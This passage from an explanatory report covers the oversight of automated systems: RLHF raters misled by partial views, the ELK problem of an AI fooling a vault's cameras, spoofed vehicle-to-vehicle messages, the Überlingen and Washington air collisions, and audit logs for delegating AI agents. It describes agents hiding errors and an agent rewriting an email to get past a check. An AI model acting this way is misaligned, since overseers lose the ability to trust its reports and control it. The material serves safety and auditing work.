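A developer who knows what the rater can't see may be able to correct for it, but some ambiguity can remain. Suppose a rater sees the log of a successful installation and thinks it equally likely that the agent had error-hiding switched on or off. If the two outcomes are worth 5 each, the rater expects 5. If hiding is worth 10 and not hiding 0, the rater also expects 5. The rater's comparisons are the same in both cases, so no amount of data can show which values are right, even though hiding errors is better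 only in the second case.

The general condition uses a matrix **B**, which turns the true values of all possible runs into the values a rater expects from what is visible. Some changes to the true values cancel out in the rater's expectations, and mathematicians call the set of these changes the kernel of **B**. Only changes that could come from rewarding individual states of the world matter, and these form a second set, im **Γ**. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the *ambiguity*:

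ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

If the overlap contains only zero, enough comparisons determine the true values up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Otherwise, some uncertainty remains no matter how many comparisons people make, even if the developer knows exactly what the rater believes.

Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated settings where standard RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. The correction requires a full account of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has for a real person, but when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in that account cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

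*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole runs with beliefs about a short list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", which is closer to how people think. The example comes from an early experiment in which raters watched video of a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, and the raters approved. A developer who knew the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball could credit their approval to grasping, which they wanted, instead of to hovering.

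This works fully only if the raters' beliefs, across everything they are shown, cover the combinations of features that can really occur. If raters always believe that two features occur together, we can't tell from their ratings which one they value. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate raters' beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

### The vault

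Better models of the rater help interpret ratings, but they give the rater no new information about what happened. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask whether the machine could be trained to supply the missing facts. In their thought experiment, an AI runs a vault that holds a diamond, using machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. A *predictor* uses the camera images and a possible plan to predict the video the camera would record if the AI carried out that plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses the plan whose video they rate highest.

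Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will record under different plans for protecting a diamond. One plan stops the thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place. The two videos look the same, but to predict the second one correctly, the model must represent the screen somewhere in its calculations. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a *reporter*, an added part of the model that reads those calculations, to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

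Training the reporter on easy cases, in which people can tell what happened, may not make it honest on hard ones, because two different kinds of reporter would pass the training. A *direct translator* turns the predictor's calculations into plain answers. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. The two agree on easy cases, so training doesn't favor the direct translator, which is the honest one. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

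More cameras would help up to a point, and Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors. But they worry that a sufficiently capable system could find a plan that fools every sensor, and that owners would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own AI.

Each of the main proposals has a known objection. Christiano and colleagues discuss the first three in the table. The others come from a contest that drew 197 entries and paid out $274,000, as described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

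| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Have one person run the vault, try to fool other people, and label what really happened | The reporter could learn to check for every trick a person might devise, and still miss tricks based on physics that people don't know |
| Use AI assistants to teach people what the predictor has learned | Teaching people may take far more computing than training the predictor did |
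| Search for the model of the world that predicts best, and have people adopt it | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond |
| Reward answers that a second AI finds useful | The reporter could pass the second AI information in code |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes a little | A small internal change can be a large change in meaning, like adding "not" to a sentence |
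| Penalise reporters that read many of the predictor's internal values | Guessing what a person would believe may take fewer values than finding out what happened |

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, rejects a proposal if it can describe any plausible case in which the proposal fails. This rule is sensible for methods that have to work on AI systems far more capable than people, but the resulting objections don't show how often a method would fail in practice. The center's later work, introduced in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, looks at how a prediction arises. If the predictor predicts that the camera will show the diamond, but for a different reason than usual, something may be wrong with the camera.

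*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that a system is honest, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The paper defines an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, so an honest system can still be wrong. If the rater would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data, training may produce a system that imitates the rater. If the rater's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every system that performs as well as possible on the training objective imitates the rater.

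One of their examples is a drone that streams its camera and lidar data to a supervisor, who can't interpret the lidar points. Dolgov had the same trouble at first with the log of the San Francisco bus case.

The theorem shows that a risk exists, but not how large it is. It applies to training methods that don't favor any one of several equally capable systems, so it might not apply to a method that examines a model's internals. It also assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't address the objection that a model may have no variable for the diamond.

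*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling each training example with the quality of the oversight behind it. Users would then ask the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would want. This might draw out knowledge that ordinary raters can't check, but no ideal evaluator takes part in training, so the method relies on the model to extrapolate in the right direction. A model that simulates human judgment could equally well extrapolate to the judgment of a somewhat sharper human. Experiments on models that researchers have trained to withhold information could help settle such questions. However, in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) warn that success on a model that is easily made to reveal the information is weak evidence that a method will work on more capable ones.

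### What an operator can do now

Nobody has a general solution to ELK, so an operator can't rely on asking the machine whether the supervisor has been misled. But ordinary measures can fix much of what goes wrong in a case like Austin.

The assistant should see the evidence relevant to the question. For a school bus, that means a few seconds of video, long enough to show whether the lights are flashing, with a close-up of the stop arms. The screen should also show when something blocks the view or when the images are several seconds old. If the car relied on lidar or radar, the assistant needs a rendering of that data too. The car's own conclusion is useful, but people tend to go along with a machine's suggestion. It is probably better to show the conclusion after the assistant has answered, and to ask the assistant again if the two disagree. Somebody has to decide in advance which source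 prevails, as with pilots who receive conflicting orders.

Questions should be worded so that a mistake leaves the car in the safer state. The Austin prompt did the opposite, since an assistant who missed the signals would answer "No", which released the car. The system could instead ask the assistant to confirm that the stop arms are folded and the lights are off. An assistant who couldn't see them would have no reason to confirm, so the car would wait. The car should also wait if the assistant answers "Can't tell", doesn't answer, or loses the connection.

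Waiting isn't always the safe choice. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of stalled Waymo cars blocked intersections and emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet. A needless wait at a school bus usually delays the traffic behind by a minute or so, but a car in front of a fire engine needs a different default. The operator has to choose a default for each kind of question.

A second assistant helps less than it seems to, because two assistants given the same input tend to make the same mistakes, as two people looking at the same blurred image would. If their errors were independent and each were wrong 2% of the time, both would be wrong only once in 2,500 cases. To make shared mistakes less likely, the second assistant should get a different view.

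Finally, operators should have reviewers re-examine a random sample of decisions using all the recorded data. Lang and colleagues mention a similar idea for training: combining many cheap ratings based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view. In the example of the two policies, full reviews would show that raters undervalue A by 0.1 and overvalue B by 0.3. Correcting for these errors again gives 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so the developer would choose A. In practice the error would vary from run to run. If its standard deviation were 0.2, 100 reviews of each policy would be enough to estimate the average error to within about 0.04.

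Suppose 1% of remote assistants' answers about school buses are wrong. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If reviewers find none, the true rate is probably below 1%, but a fleet that sends 10,000 such questions a year could still get nearly 100 wrong answers. An operator could reasonably review every answer that let a car move past a school bus and sample the routine ones.

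The sample has to include decisions that ended well, and reviewers should judge each case before they learn the assistant's answer. They should also use records from outside the company when available, such as the Austin district's bus footage.

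## Checking messages between vehicles and between aircraft

If the school bus in Austin had carried a vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio, it could have broadcast that its stop arms were out, and the Waymo car would not have had to send a question to a person. But the car would then have needed a way to check whether the broadcast was true.

In the United States, SAE's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024) sets the format of vehicle-to-vehicle messages. A car sends the basic safety message ten times a second. It contains a temporary identifier, a counter, the time, the car's position and how accurate that position is, its speed, heading, acceleration, steering angle and brake status, and its length and width. A receiver within about 300 metres can usually pick it up.

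The sender signs each message with a secret key. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate issued by an authority that the receiver trusts. If anyone changes a single digit on the way, the check fails. A valid signature proves that a device with an approved key sent exactly this message, but the content may still be false, as with a signed sensor reading. The sender may have a faulty satellite receiver or be an attacker using a working radio from a scrapped car.

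These messages take little space to store. If 100 cars are in range and each sends ten 300-byte signed messages a second, a receiver gets 0.3 MB a second. That is 4.2 MB in a 14-second window, compared with 290 MB for the lidar in the earlier example. An operator therefore has little excuse for not keeping every message, with its signature, arrival time and signal strength, so that an auditor can repeat all the checks below.

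### Does the message fit the laws of motion?

Suppose two messages from the same car, stamped 0.1 second apart, give positions 15 metres apart. The implied speed is

v = 15 m / 0.1 s = 150 m/s

or 540 km/h, so at least one of the positions or times is wrong. If the receiver had missed four messages in between, the gap would be 0.5 seconds and the implied speed 30 m/s, which is normal on a motorway. The check therefore has to use the sender's time stamps and counter instead of assuming that every message arrived.

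Small jumps in position are harder to judge. If each position can be off by 1.5 metres, a parked car can seem to move 3 metres between messages sent 0.1 seconds apart, which implies a speed of 30 m/s. Over one second, the same error adds only 3 m/s. Comparing positions over a longer window reduces false alarms, but the receiver takes longer to detect a real problem.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses five kinds of false message from VeReMi, a public test set. Some are much easier for a receiver to catch than others.

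| False data | What can expose it | When it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| The same position every time | The stated speed is above zero | The sender also reports that it has parked |
| A new random position every time | The implied speed | Almost never for long |
| A random speed | The change in position | When the random value happens to be close |
| The true position plus a fixed offset | The receiver's own sensors | When the receiver can't see the car |
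| True data sent late | The time stamp, compared with the arrival time | When the sender also changes the time stamp |

A fixed offset in the reported position passes every test of motion because it cancels out when the receiver subtracts one position from the next. An offset of 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, can make a car that is safely in the next lane appear to be in the receiver's path. An auditor should ask for a detector's results on each kind of false message, since a good average may come mostly from catching random positions.

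### Does it fit what the receiver can measure?

A vehicle that receives a vehicle-to-vehicle message can compare the sender's stated position with its own camera, radar and lidar data. If lidar pulses pass through the place where a car should be and reflect off a wall behind it, the place is empty. If a truck blocks the view, the lidar can't show whether the car is there. This limits the check, because drivers would benefit most from messages about vehicles they cannot see.

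The radio signal itself gives some evidence, since it generally weakens with distance. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) proposes two tests that use it. The receiver drops a report if the sender's stated position is beyond radio range plus a margin. It also drops the report if the stated distance differs too much from the distance d̂ that it estimates from the signal:

|d_stated − d̂| > τ·d̂

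where τ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3 and a perfect estimate, a sender 100 metres away could state any distance from 70 to 130 metres. It could also state any direction, so a car behind the receiver could pretend to be in front.

Real estimates are noisy. If the error in d̂ has a standard deviation of 15%, an honest car fails this second test about 6% of the time, or once every second or two at ten messages a second. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* therefore has the receiver drop a report that fails, without lowering the sender's trust score. A version that lowered the score reduced trust in honest senders. Neither test works on forwarded reports, because the receiver has no signal from the original sender.

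### Do other senders agree?

Agreement among several cars is good evidence only if each one made its own observation. If three cars repeat a fourth car's report of ice on the road, the receiver has four messages but only one observation. Forwarded messages should keep the original sender's signature so that a receiver or auditor can count the observations correctly.

One device can also pretend to be several cars. To protect drivers' privacy, the American design gives each car about 20 certificates that are all valid during the same week, and the car switches between them every few minutes. Someone who extracts the keys could use all 20 at once to outvote the honest cars nearby. Several owners could also collude. A simple count of votes will not expose the fake cars, but signal measurements may show that all 20 are transmitting from the same place.

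An invented car can get past all of these checks. Suppose an attacker at the roadside broadcasts messages that appear to come from a car 60 metres ahead of the receiver, hidden by a truck. The messages report that the car is travelling at 20 m/s, then brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 33 metres. The reported positions, speeds and brake status are consistent with each other. The signal strength also matches the reported distance, because the attacker is about 60 metres from the receiver. The attacker uses a second certificate to pose as another car that confirms the first. The receiver has no measurement that contradicts the messages.

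A sensible design limits what a warning from another vehicle can do by itself. The car could ease off the accelerator and prepare its brakes, but brake hard only when its own sensors or an independent source confirm the danger. The drawback is that when the warning is true, waiting half a second for confirmation at 20 m/s uses up 10 metres. Re-running the log without the message would show how much it affected the car's behaviour.

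### When cars share what they see

Some systems also broadcast information about objects the sender has detected, such as pedestrians and cyclists who have no radio. Engineers call this *collective* or *collaborative perception*. In San Francisco, a car on the other side of the bus could have reported the pedestrian whom the Waymo car detected only from faint reflections.

The sender signs its report of a pedestrian, but the pedestrian has no cryptographic key to confirm it. The report may be deliberately false, the sender's detector may have made a mistake, or the sender may have misjudged its own position and so misplaced everything it saw. A receiver can at least check whether the sender could have seen the object from where it was, and look for a third car with a clear view of the same spot.

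Cars can share raw sensor data, learned features or a finished list of objects, and the trade-offs are the same as when a recorder stores them. An auditor reading learned features could not tell whether they included a pedestrian who did not exist.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested false data of this kind in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024). Their attacks succeeded more than 86% of the time in simulation. Their defence has cars share maps of the space each has found empty or occupied, and look for contradictions. In simulation, this defence caught 91.5% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. That is a good result if attacks are frequent, but if only one case in 1,000 were false, the defence would raise about 30 false alarms for every attack it caught. It can also only find contradictions in places that another car has seen.

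### What changing identities costs an auditor

If a car always broadcast the same identity, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it from its owner's home to a clinic. Changing the identity every five minutes makes an hour's drive appear in the receivers' records as 12 unrelated cars.

Changing a car's identifier every five minutes also hides patterns an auditor would want to find. Over an hour, a radio that reports a wrong position once in each five-minute period looks like 12 cars with one error each. An auditor can sometimes link the records by position, since a car that disappears at one point and a new one that appears 2 metres farther on are probably the same car. This works best on an empty road, where changing identifiers also protects the driver's privacy least.

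The American design divides the information needed to link certificates among several organisations, so that no single one can track a driver. When the system expels a misbehaving radio, it publishes enough information for receivers to recognise that radio's later certificates, but not its earlier ones. An investigator who needs to identify the earlier ones has to get the organisations to cooperate, and should find out in advance what legal authority that takes and how long they keep the records. The car's own recorder is a simpler source if it stores which identifiers the car used and when.

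Receivers can report suspicious messages to the authority that issues certificates. NHTSA's proposal to require V2V radios in new cars (Federal Register, 2017) covered both signing messages and reporting misbehaviour. NHTSA withdrew it in 2023.

As of 2026, carmakers install V2V radios voluntarily, and most cars on the road neither send nor receive V2V messages. Volkswagen has sold cars with these radios in Europe since the eighth-generation Golf, and several Chinese manufacturers fit them. There are two incompatible radio standards, one derived from Wi-Fi and the other from mobile phones, and American regulators have chosen the second. If one car in ten had a compatible radio, both cars would have one in only 1% of random encounters, and a third equipped car could confirm a message even less often. For now, a missing message is almost no evidence that the road is clear.

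### How two aircraft agree on opposite manoeuvres

Airliners have used machine-to-machine messages to avoid collisions since the 1990s, and they rely less on what the other craft reports about itself. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose *transponders* (radios that answer automatically) reply. TCAS times each reply to work out the distance, much as lidar does with light. It reads the altitude from the reply itself, so it depends on the other aircraft's instruments for that measurement.

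TCAS divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed to estimate the time until they are closest. At high altitude, it issues a *traffic advisory* at about 48 seconds, alerting the crew to look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory* (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or adjust vertical speed. TCAS II, the version airliners carry, never issues instructions to turn.

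Two aircraft would gain no separation if both climbed, so their computers have to coordinate. Each computer works out whether climbing or descending would give more separation, favoring options that don't cross the other aircraft's altitude. The first to choose sends the other a restriction. If it has chosen to descend, for example, the message forbids the other aircraft from passing below it, so the other has to climb. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address changes its choice, which always breaks the tie because every address is unique.

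The computers can settle all this in about a second, but pilots have to fly the resulting maneuver, and the logic assumes they will start within five seconds.

### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. The aircraft were flying at right angles to each other at about 36,000 feet, and a controller in Zurich was directing both.

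| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: traffic | TCAS: traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller: descend quickly to 35,000 feet | – |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: climb | TCAS: descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller: descend quickly (repeated) | – |
| 21:35:10 | – | TCAS: descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: climb faster | – |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

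The recorded distances confirm that TCAS worked as designed. The aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart at the first advisory and 7.11 at the second, and were closing at about 0.2 nautical miles a second, so they were 49 and then 35 seconds from their closest point. TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend because it was very slightly lower.

The Tupolev's crew was already starting to descend when its RA came. One pilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The crew did not consider that the other aircraft had very probably just received the opposite instruction.

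According to a EUROCONTROL analysis that BFU cites, the two aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had accurately followed their first TCAS resolution advisories. BFU also concluded that the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if the Boeing had not also descended in response to TCAS.

TCAS can reverse an RA when a crew does the opposite of what it advised. The version on these aircraft could do so only if the aircraft had already swapped vertical order by more than 100 feet. They descended together, within 100 feet of each other vertically, so this never happened. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. In EUROCONTROL's simulation, it produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

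The controller could not see any of this. His equipment did not display RAs, and his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. The visual warning of aircraft getting too close was off for maintenance, and he did not know. The phone lines were also out of service for most of the final minutes. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning more than two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to call Zurich. The Zurich controller's colleague was resting, a practice management had long tolerated, so the Zurich controller was covering two workstations and guiding a third aircraft on another frequency.

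The Boeing's crew reported its TCAS descent by radio 23 seconds after the RA. The two pilots spoke over each other at first, and then a call from the third aircraft came in at the other workstation, so the controller heard none of the report. He had seen the Tupolev begin to descend and believed he had solved the problem.

The method investigators used to recover the Boeing's side of the exchange is worth copying when auditing machine messages. The crash destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's computer had stored the Boeing's altitude and its RA to descend. That record did not include the later advisory to descend faster, because the two computers don't exchange such advisories. Investigators found that advisory on the Boeing's cockpit voice recorder. A receiver's log can replace a sender's lost log, but only for the information that passed between them.

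### What changed afterwards

The written rules in 2002 gave pilots contradictory guidance on TCAS. The Tupolev's manual treated visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also instructed pilots to follow an RA that conflicted with a clearance. BFU counted these contradictions among the causes of the accident.

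In October 2002 BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, require pilots to follow an RA whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) quotes a manual from the American carrier PSA Airlines that tells pilots to respond promptly to an RA even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions.

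The software changed more slowly. Version 7.1 of TCAS II, which has better reversal logic, became compulsory for airliners in European airspace in December 2015. The PSA airliner that crashed near Washington in 2025 still had version 7.0, as did the aircraft at Überlingen, though the older version made no difference in the Washington crash.

### Should controllers see the advisories?

The BFU also recommended sending RAs automatically to controllers' screens (*RA downlink*). Controllers are not supposed to give an aircraft instructions that contradict its RA, but they now often have to wait for a busy pilot to tell them about it.

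The best evidence for the downlink comes from a simulation by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Controllers gave contradictory instructions only when they did not have the downlink. With it, they remembered more about resolution advisories (RAs) caused by pilot or controller error. The experiment found no sign that they focused on the RA and neglected other traffic.

Other studies are less encouraging. A separate EUROCONTROL simulation, of the crowded airspace around airports, tested the downlink unfairly by giving it a more difficult mix of RAs. SESAR's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014), from Europe's air traffic research programme, found the display feasible but reached no firm conclusion about its safety benefit, the right procedure or the screen design. Its simulation could not reproduce authentic RAs. Licu (2015), in *Why display TCAS resolution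 advisories at controller working positions*, likewise wrote that none of the earlier studies had demonstrated convincing benefits. Most of these studies failed to measure a benefit, but they did not show that there is none.

Critics also have practical objections. In *TCAS philosophies*, ATC Watcher, an anonymous contributor to a pilots' forum, points out that the display may lag behind a reversal and show the wrong direction. The display also shows only that TCAS issued an RA, not whether the pilot is following it. The same post cites a survey of four European airlines in which pilots ignored or opposed about 10% of RAs. That figure is second-hand, but Überlingen shows that pilots do sometimes act against RAs.

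At Überlingen, the downlink could not have prevented the controller's first instruction, which came seven seconds before the RA. The second came seven seconds after the RA. On a screen that refreshed every 12 seconds, the RA would have had a little better than an even chance of appearing by then, and the controller would have had almost no time to read it. A faster link would have helped more, and BFU suggested using aircraft's own position broadcasts for this. The safest display would probably show at first only that an RA is active, without its direction. A controller who saw this would know to stop giving the aircraft instructions to climb or descend, and the display would still be correct if the RA reversed.

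### Who could receive what near Washington

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The accident involved transponder replies and ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft broadcasts its altitude, speed and satellite-derived position at least once a second. Aircraft send these messages with *ADS-B Out* equipment and receive them with *ADS-B In* equipment.

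| | Airliner | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Answered transponder queries | Yes | Yes |
| Broadcast its position (ADS-B Out) | Yes | No |
| Received broadcasts (ADS-B In) | No | On tablets only |
| Had TCAS | Yes | No |

The helicopter had not broadcast its position since mechanics installed its transponder in 2023. The broadcast setting was off, and the time-source setting was wrong. Army procedures called for silence on sensitive flights, including some training, so the helicopter's silence would not have looked like a fault. But the NTSB found that seven other helicopters in the same battalion had also stopped broadcasting during 2023, although their broadcast setting was on. They had the same wrong time-source code, 153 instead of 059, and correcting it restored the broadcasts.

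Plausibility checks only test messages that arrive, so they cannot find a vehicle that fails to transmit. To find one, an auditor needs a list of every vehicle that should be transmitting and a log from an independent receiver to compare with it. The cockpit switch is poor evidence that an aircraft is transmitting, since it was on in seven helicopters that were not.

The helicopter wasn't broadcasting its position, but an airliner with ADS-B In could still have received it, because American ground stations rebroadcast the radar positions of aircraft that don't send their own. The NTSB used the recorded data to simulate the alerts that a suitable display would have given. The first would have come 59 seconds before the collision and announced traffic ahead, low, three miles away and descending. A second would have come 35 seconds before the collision. The crew actually received a single TCAS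 warning, "Traffic, traffic", 19 seconds before the collision, with no spoken indication of where to look.

The helicopter's tablets could have displayed an alert 48 seconds before the collision. Pilots strapped the tablets to their thighs and had to tilt their heads down to see them, and the NTSB (2026) concluded in a presentation that this crew probably didn't look at them on that part of the route. Their helmets could not play the tablets' sound. The tablets may well have displayed the alert without either pilot noticing it.

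These simulations show when the alerts would have come, but not whether the crews would have seen each other in the dark and avoided the collision. ADS-B In doesn't tell pilots how to manoeuvre. TCAS does, by issuing resolution advisories, but the airliner was too low to get one. To prevent false alarms near the ground, TCAS doesn't issue them below about 900 feet during a descent.

The NTSB therefore also asked the MIT Lincoln Laboratory to simulate other collision-avoidance systems, including ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. ACAS X checks ADS-B data against the aircraft's transponder replies and uses the replies if the two disagree. This check protects ACAS X from some false broadcasts, which matters because ADS-B messages carry no signature. The laboratory measured the risk of a near miss, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

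| Change from the TCAS rules in force | Reduction in near-miss risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS X on the airliner, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| Draft helicopter version of ACAS X, airliner's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

All three figures assume that pilots obey every RA within five seconds, which the Tupolev's crew did not do. They also come from variations on a single encounter, so they don't show how many false alarms the lower limits would cause at other airports. Replacing TCAS with ACAS X on the airliner would not have produced an RA, because the current version of ACAS X has the same height limits. The standard for the airliner version has existed since 2018, but no airline was using it when the NTSB reported in January 2026.

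The NTSB recommends that every aircraft required to broadcast its position (ADS-B Out) also carry equipment to receive other aircraft's broadcasts (ADS-B In), with alerts the crew can hear. In February, the NTSB (2026) told Congress that it could not support the ALERT Act as drafted, partly because the bill would not impose that requirement. At the time, American rules required aircraft in most controlled airspace to broadcast their positions but did not require any of them to receive such broadcasts.

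## Recording and reading messages between AI agents

The collision-avoidance computers (TCAS) on two aircraft can send each other only a few restrictions, such as an order not to pass below the other aircraft. AI agents can ask each other for almost anything in ordinary language, and can pass on permission to spend money or change files, so a useful record of their messages has to include the instruction itself as well as the sender and the time.

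A *delegation chain* is the sequence of people and agents through which a task and the authority to do it passed. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example that involves three companies. A traveller asks a personal agent for a cheap flight. The personal agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the traveller cannot tell whose agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

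### A flight booking, record by record

In this simplified version, the airline offers a booking tool instead of an agent. The details are invented.

| Record | Follows | Kept by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request, 10:00:00 | – | Traveller's app | Cheapest refundable economy seat to Lisbon on 14 May |
| 2. Approval, 10:00:20 | 1 | Traveller's app | Personal agent may spend up to €300 until 11:00 |
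| 3. Delegation, 10:00:25 | 2 | Personal agent | Agency's agent to book a seat to Lisbon on 14 May, for up to €300, by 10:30 |
| 4. Tool call, 10:00:40 | 3 | Airline | Agency's agent requests a non-refundable business seat at €290 |
| 5. Result, 10:00:41 | 4 | Airline | Ticket issued as requested |

Record 3 shows that the personal agent left out "cheapest", "refundable" and "economy". The agency's agent made a strange choice but did not contradict its instruction. It would have been at fault if record 3 had contained the full request. The airline would have been at fault if record 4 had requested economy and record 5 had shown business class. The price stayed within the limit, so a log of permissions and payments alone would show nothing wrong.

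Each record also needs a trace number shared by the whole chain and the identities of the agent that acted and the person it acted for. The "Follows" column is just as important, because the agency's agent may handle hundreds of bookings a minute.

### What drops out between companies

Developers mostly use two protocols for such chains. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. The table describes their 2025 versions, but both protocols are still changing, so an auditor should check the version in use.

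| Needed for the audit | A2A, between agents | MCP, from agent to tool |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Text or data in the message | Tool name and arguments |
| Identifier | Message, task and conversation numbers | Request number |
| Calling company or agent | Login details, outside the message | Login details, outside the message |
| Person who started the chain | No required field | No required field |
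| That person's approval | No required field | No required field |
| Link to the step before | Optional, within the same conversation | Optional extra data |

The identity of whoever started a request is usually the first information to be lost. The agency's agent logs in to the airline with the agency's credentials, so the airline knows which agency called but not which agent or person started the chain. The booking includes the passenger's name, but the passenger may not be the person who gave the order. MCP also forbids a tool server from passing the login token it received to another service. This rule improves security, because a misused token could open other accounts, but companies then have to record the link between the two logins separately.

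A2A also labels every message from the calling side "user", even when the caller is an agent, so an auditor reading the log could mistake an agent's instruction for a person's.

Instructions change each time one agent passes them to another, and A2A lets agents work together without revealing their memory, tools or internal plans. The traveller's company can keep the request it sent to the agency, and the airline can keep the call it received, but only the agency can show how the request led to the call. The record of a person's approval usually stays in the app where they gave it. MCP recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require the call to include evidence that anyone approved it.

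*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a similar gap within a single system. Agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not the fact that A started the task or that B chose the add-on during the run. An auditor who read only the log would probably blame B.

They also prove that a missing field can make it impossible to judge compliance from a log. Suppose a company lets an agent use a certain tool only after a person approves. If no record has a field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. The right verdict is then "undecidable", and auditors should be willing to write that. Recording only successful actions causes a similar problem. In another of their examples, a check blocks an agent's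 email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. Without a record of the first attempt, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

### Linking the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every party record its own side of the chain. The user's app would record requests and approvals, agents would record their actions and delegations, and services would record the calls they received. A fourth type of record would track permission changes, so an auditor could replay them and find what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. Web requests would carry the shared trace number, the previous step, the current actor, the person or agent it acts for, the chain so far and the permissions in force.

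With records like these, an auditor can run two mechanical checks on each delegation. A subagent (an agent started by another agent) should have no permission its parent lacks, and its permission should not outlast its parent's:

S_child ⊆ S_parent and t_child ≤ t_parent

where S is a set of permissions and t is the time they expire.

Reviewers can practice on the draft's own sample records, which appear to contain two discrepancies. In one sample, an agent with permission to write to a calendar gives a subagent permission to send email. The subagent's permission correctly expires before the parent's, at 10:30 rather than 11:00, but the parent could not validly grant email access unless it also held an email permission that the samples don't include. In another sample, the agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but the record of the user granting write access is timestamped 10:02. These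 are probably oversights, since the samples are separate illustrations that happen to share a trace number, but either would be a reason to investigate in a real log.

Both checks rely on knowing which agent sent each message. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alaskar (2026) tested a system that kept each agent in its own container and passed all their messages through a relay. The relay stopped a compromised agent from breaking the routing rules, but the agent could still use another agent's name, and the relay recorded that false name in the audit ledger. A revised relay fixed this by taking the sender's identity from the agent's login credentials instead of from the message. Auditors should check which source a log uses for the sender's identity.

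The available remedies are at very different stages.

| Remedy | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| W3C Trace Context | A trace number that web services pass along | Published standard, widely used |
| OpenTelemetry conventions for AI | Common names for agents, model calls and tool calls | In use, but not final in early 2026 |
| OAuth token exchange | A token naming both the user and whoever acts for the user | Published standard since 2020, optional |
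| Workload identifiers | A name for a running agent, tied to a key it keeps | Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Links between requests, delegations, permissions and actions | Draft by two individuals, version of 7 September 2026 |

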